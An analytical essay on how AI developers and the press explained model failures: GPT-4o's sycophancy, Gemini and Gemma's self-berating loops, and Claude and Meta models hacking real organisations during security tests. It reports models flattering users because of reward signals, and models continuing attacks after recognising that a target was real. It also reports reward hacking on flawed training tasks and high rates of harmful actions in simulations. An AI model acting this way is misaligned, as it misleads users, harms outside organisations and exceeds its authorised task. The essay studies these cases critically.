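OpenAI's account of its failure is much further from the software view. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. They changed the model's written instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

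OpenAI explained that late in training, it rewards a model's answers based on several measures, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, had together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

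OpenAI's account includes no faulty line of code. The training program worked as its engineers intended, but it produced a model that flattered people, which OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". "Goals" may be too strong a word, since a model can flatter people because flattery scored well in training. But OpenAI later described the same mismatch between how the model behaved and what the company wanted.

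A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator gave an explanation closer to xAI's. Pliny claimed to have obtained the instructions that OpenAI gave GPT-4o before and after the withdrawal, and to have spotted changes that could have caused the flattery. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI blamed training, although it also used new instructions to reduce the flattery quickly.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. It promised to add a test for flattery and to hold back future releases over behavioural problems, but warned that its tests would never catch every problem.

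OpenAI went back to an earlier version of the model, as software companies do after a bad update. This worked, as it does with ordinary software, because the earlier version still existed. Unlike a patch, it did not require anyone to know which change had caused the flattery, and it removed any improvements in the update along with the faults. OpenAI published its explanation four days after it began withdrawing the update, too soon to show whether later models, trained on similarly imperfect scores, would flatter people again.

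OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised refinements to training and instructions. The blogger Simon Willison criticised it as "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was delighted with OpenAI's longer, later statement and compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". Willison had just read and quoted an explanation of how training shapes a model, so using the word "bug" doesn't show that someone holds the software view.

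### Why Gemini insulted itself

In the summer of 2025, users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, shared screenshots of it berating itself during programming tasks. In one reply it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually all universes. In another it said nobody could trust it any more and deleted the code it had written. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) quotes the reply that Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, posted on X on 7 August. He called the problem "an annoying infinite looping bug" that Google was working to fix, and joked that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". The title of *Incident 1173* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also attributes the behaviour to a bug.

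"Looping" is a fair description of what users saw. A language model chooses each word based partly on what it has already written, so one self-critical sentence can make another more likely. Engineers could patch the ordinary software around the model to cut off replies that keep repeating themselves. But a loop can repeat anything, and Kilpatrick's short post did not explain why Gemini repeated insults about itself.

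In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model scored the replies from 0, for no sign of distress, to 10, for complete breakdown. Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download, showed the most distress. In eight-round conversations, over 70 per cent of the larger Gemma model's runs reached a score of 5 or more, compared with under 1 per cent for other developers' models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticised itself harshly, but without the gibberish that Gemma sometimes produced.

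Anyone can run Gemma with their own software, so a fault in Google's chat program cannot explain its outbursts. Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma before and after the later stages of training. They gave both versions the calm opening of a reply and had them continue it. Strong distress appeared in 6 per cent of the finished model's continuations and 2 per cent of the earlier version's. It appeared in none of the continuations by finished models from two other families. Later training seems to have made the problem worse in Gemma and better in the other families.

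They also repaired it by training Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, one distressed and one calm, to favour the calm one. Strongly distressed replies fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent, even on questions unrelated to puzzles, and the model did no worse at mathematics or science. That supports Kilpatrick's assumption that engineers can fix this kind of problem. But when the researchers started the retrained model partway through an extreme breakdown, it continued the breakdown 38 per cent of the time. Training Gemma only on calm replies, without distressed ones for contrast, did not work.

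These results make training the most likely source of Gemini's behaviour too, but they don't prove it. Google does not release Gemini's weights, so the researchers could not compare its earlier and later versions or try their repair on it. Two of the three researchers also work for Anthropic, a competitor of Google. Their results do not show that Google's fix failed, because the company may have stopped the endless repetition without changing the self-criticism.

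### Anthropic's changing account

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that builds such tests, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the ordinary software that runs the test.

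There are good arguments for this. The models could not have reached anyone if the connection had been closed. Their instructions in the exercise were to break into something, and they had reason to treat what they found as part of it. Engineers can also check a connection before every test, much as they can check a date rule.

But an open connection doesn't explain why the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. One recognised in its written reasoning that a target was a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5, a more capable model, noted the signs but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, while a third model stopped.

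A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident and partly withdrew the July account. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

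Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the record of the incident after editing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on what the model did, and only unmistakable evidence made it stop. The company also tested several models in a simulated exercise with a similar mistake in its set-up. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. All the models were given the same exercise, so the difference must come from the models. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure. In its replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

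Some of the behaviour may come from mistakes in ordinary code. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks that a program scores automatically, and some of these tasks let a model earn a high score by cheating. When the company froze changes to its tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than a tenth of them for various faults. As an experiment, it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model would take harmful steps to get a better score.

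An engineer can fix a bug in a scoring program, but the fix won't remove behaviour that a model has already learned from it. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after noticing signs of this kind of cheating. Learning from faulty scoring only partly explains the break-ins. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common during training.

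All of this is Anthropic's judgement of its own products, although it has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less flattering account than its first one. But people who read only the first account, from July, got an explanation that the company no longer fully endorses.

The incidents also bear on the belief that people can always stop an AI system, because an off switch helps little if nobody knows that something is wrong. xAI disabled Grok within a day, and OpenAI decided against its update within a weekend, in both cases after the public had seen the behaviour. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents it disclosed in July until about three months after the earliest of them, and the fourth, from January, came to light in August. A member of Congress pointed out in a letter to Anthropic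 that the company began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure (Casar, 2026).

### Meta's short statement

Meta's disclosure on 5 August 2026 closely resembled Anthropic's first account. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta added that the model had exploited a weakness in another firm's service, much as other companies' models had done. Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague" on American public radio, in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

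The misconfiguration explains how Meta's model could reach an outside company but not why the model attacked it. In a letter to Meta's chief executive two days later, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester refused to accept the misconfiguration as an excuse. She asked how Meta had trained the model, whether it had told the model to stay within the rules, and whether it had re-run the model from earlier points to find out what the model was trying to do (Blunt Rochester, 2026). Similar re-runs were part of the reason Anthropic changed its mind.

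In places the letter errs in the opposite direction. It describes the three companies' incidents as a pattern of "malicious behavior", but a model can behave badly without malice or a bug, and Anthropic saw no sign of any aim beyond the exercise. The letter also describes the models as having succeeded in getting onto the internet, whereas by Anthropic's and Meta's accounts, their models found a connection that was already open.

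### Glitches, breakouts and rogue models

Companies differ in whether their explanations of failures present AI as ordinary software. A user who read OpenAI's report on GPT-4o would learn that nobody wrote the flattery into the model, while one who saw only Kilpatrick's post about Gemini might well assume that a programmer had made a mistake. Kilpatrick's post takes a few seconds to read and OpenAI's report takes perhaps fifteen minutes, so more people may well have taken in the simpler message. This is a guess, because the statements contain no evidence of who read or believed them.

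Most people hear about such failures through the press, which can change the explanation again. xAI blamed an update to a code path, which the headline of *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) called a "Code Glitch". After a Meta model broke into another company during testing, Meta said that the test was misconfigured, but the OECD's automatically written summary, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), refers to "a misconfigured AI model". This wording suggests that an engineer could fix the model by correcting a setting, which is the simplest form of the repair belief.

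Some other reports made the models sound more wilful than the companies had. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of their test environment, although Anthropic had denied that any of them deliberately tried to escape. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models". By contrast, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and quoted Anthropic's assessment on the misconfiguration. In that assessment, Anthropic had also written that the behaviour of Mythos 5 worried it most.

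These examples show that reporters used both kinds of language, sometimes about the same event, but they don't show how often reporters used each. The effect of these words on readers is conjecture. "Glitch" might suggest an accident that engineers have already dealt with, or a company too careless to test its products. "Rogue" might frighten people, or lead them to blame the model rather than its maker.

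Earlier research offers only indirect evidence on how the wording used to describe an AI failure affects people. Rapp and colleagues interviewed ChatGPT users who were reacting to failures they had seen themselves, not to a newspaper's description. Langer and colleagues varied the name of a system, but not the word for its failure.

A framing experiment could easily measure the effect of press wording. Each group would read the same report of the Claude incidents with a different key word, then say who was to blame and how likely a similar incident was within a year. The experiment would benefit from one more group that reads Anthropic's September account, because readers who learn that newer models still misbehaved in about 30 per cent of simulations may judge the chance of a repeat very differently from readers who have read about a misconfigured test.
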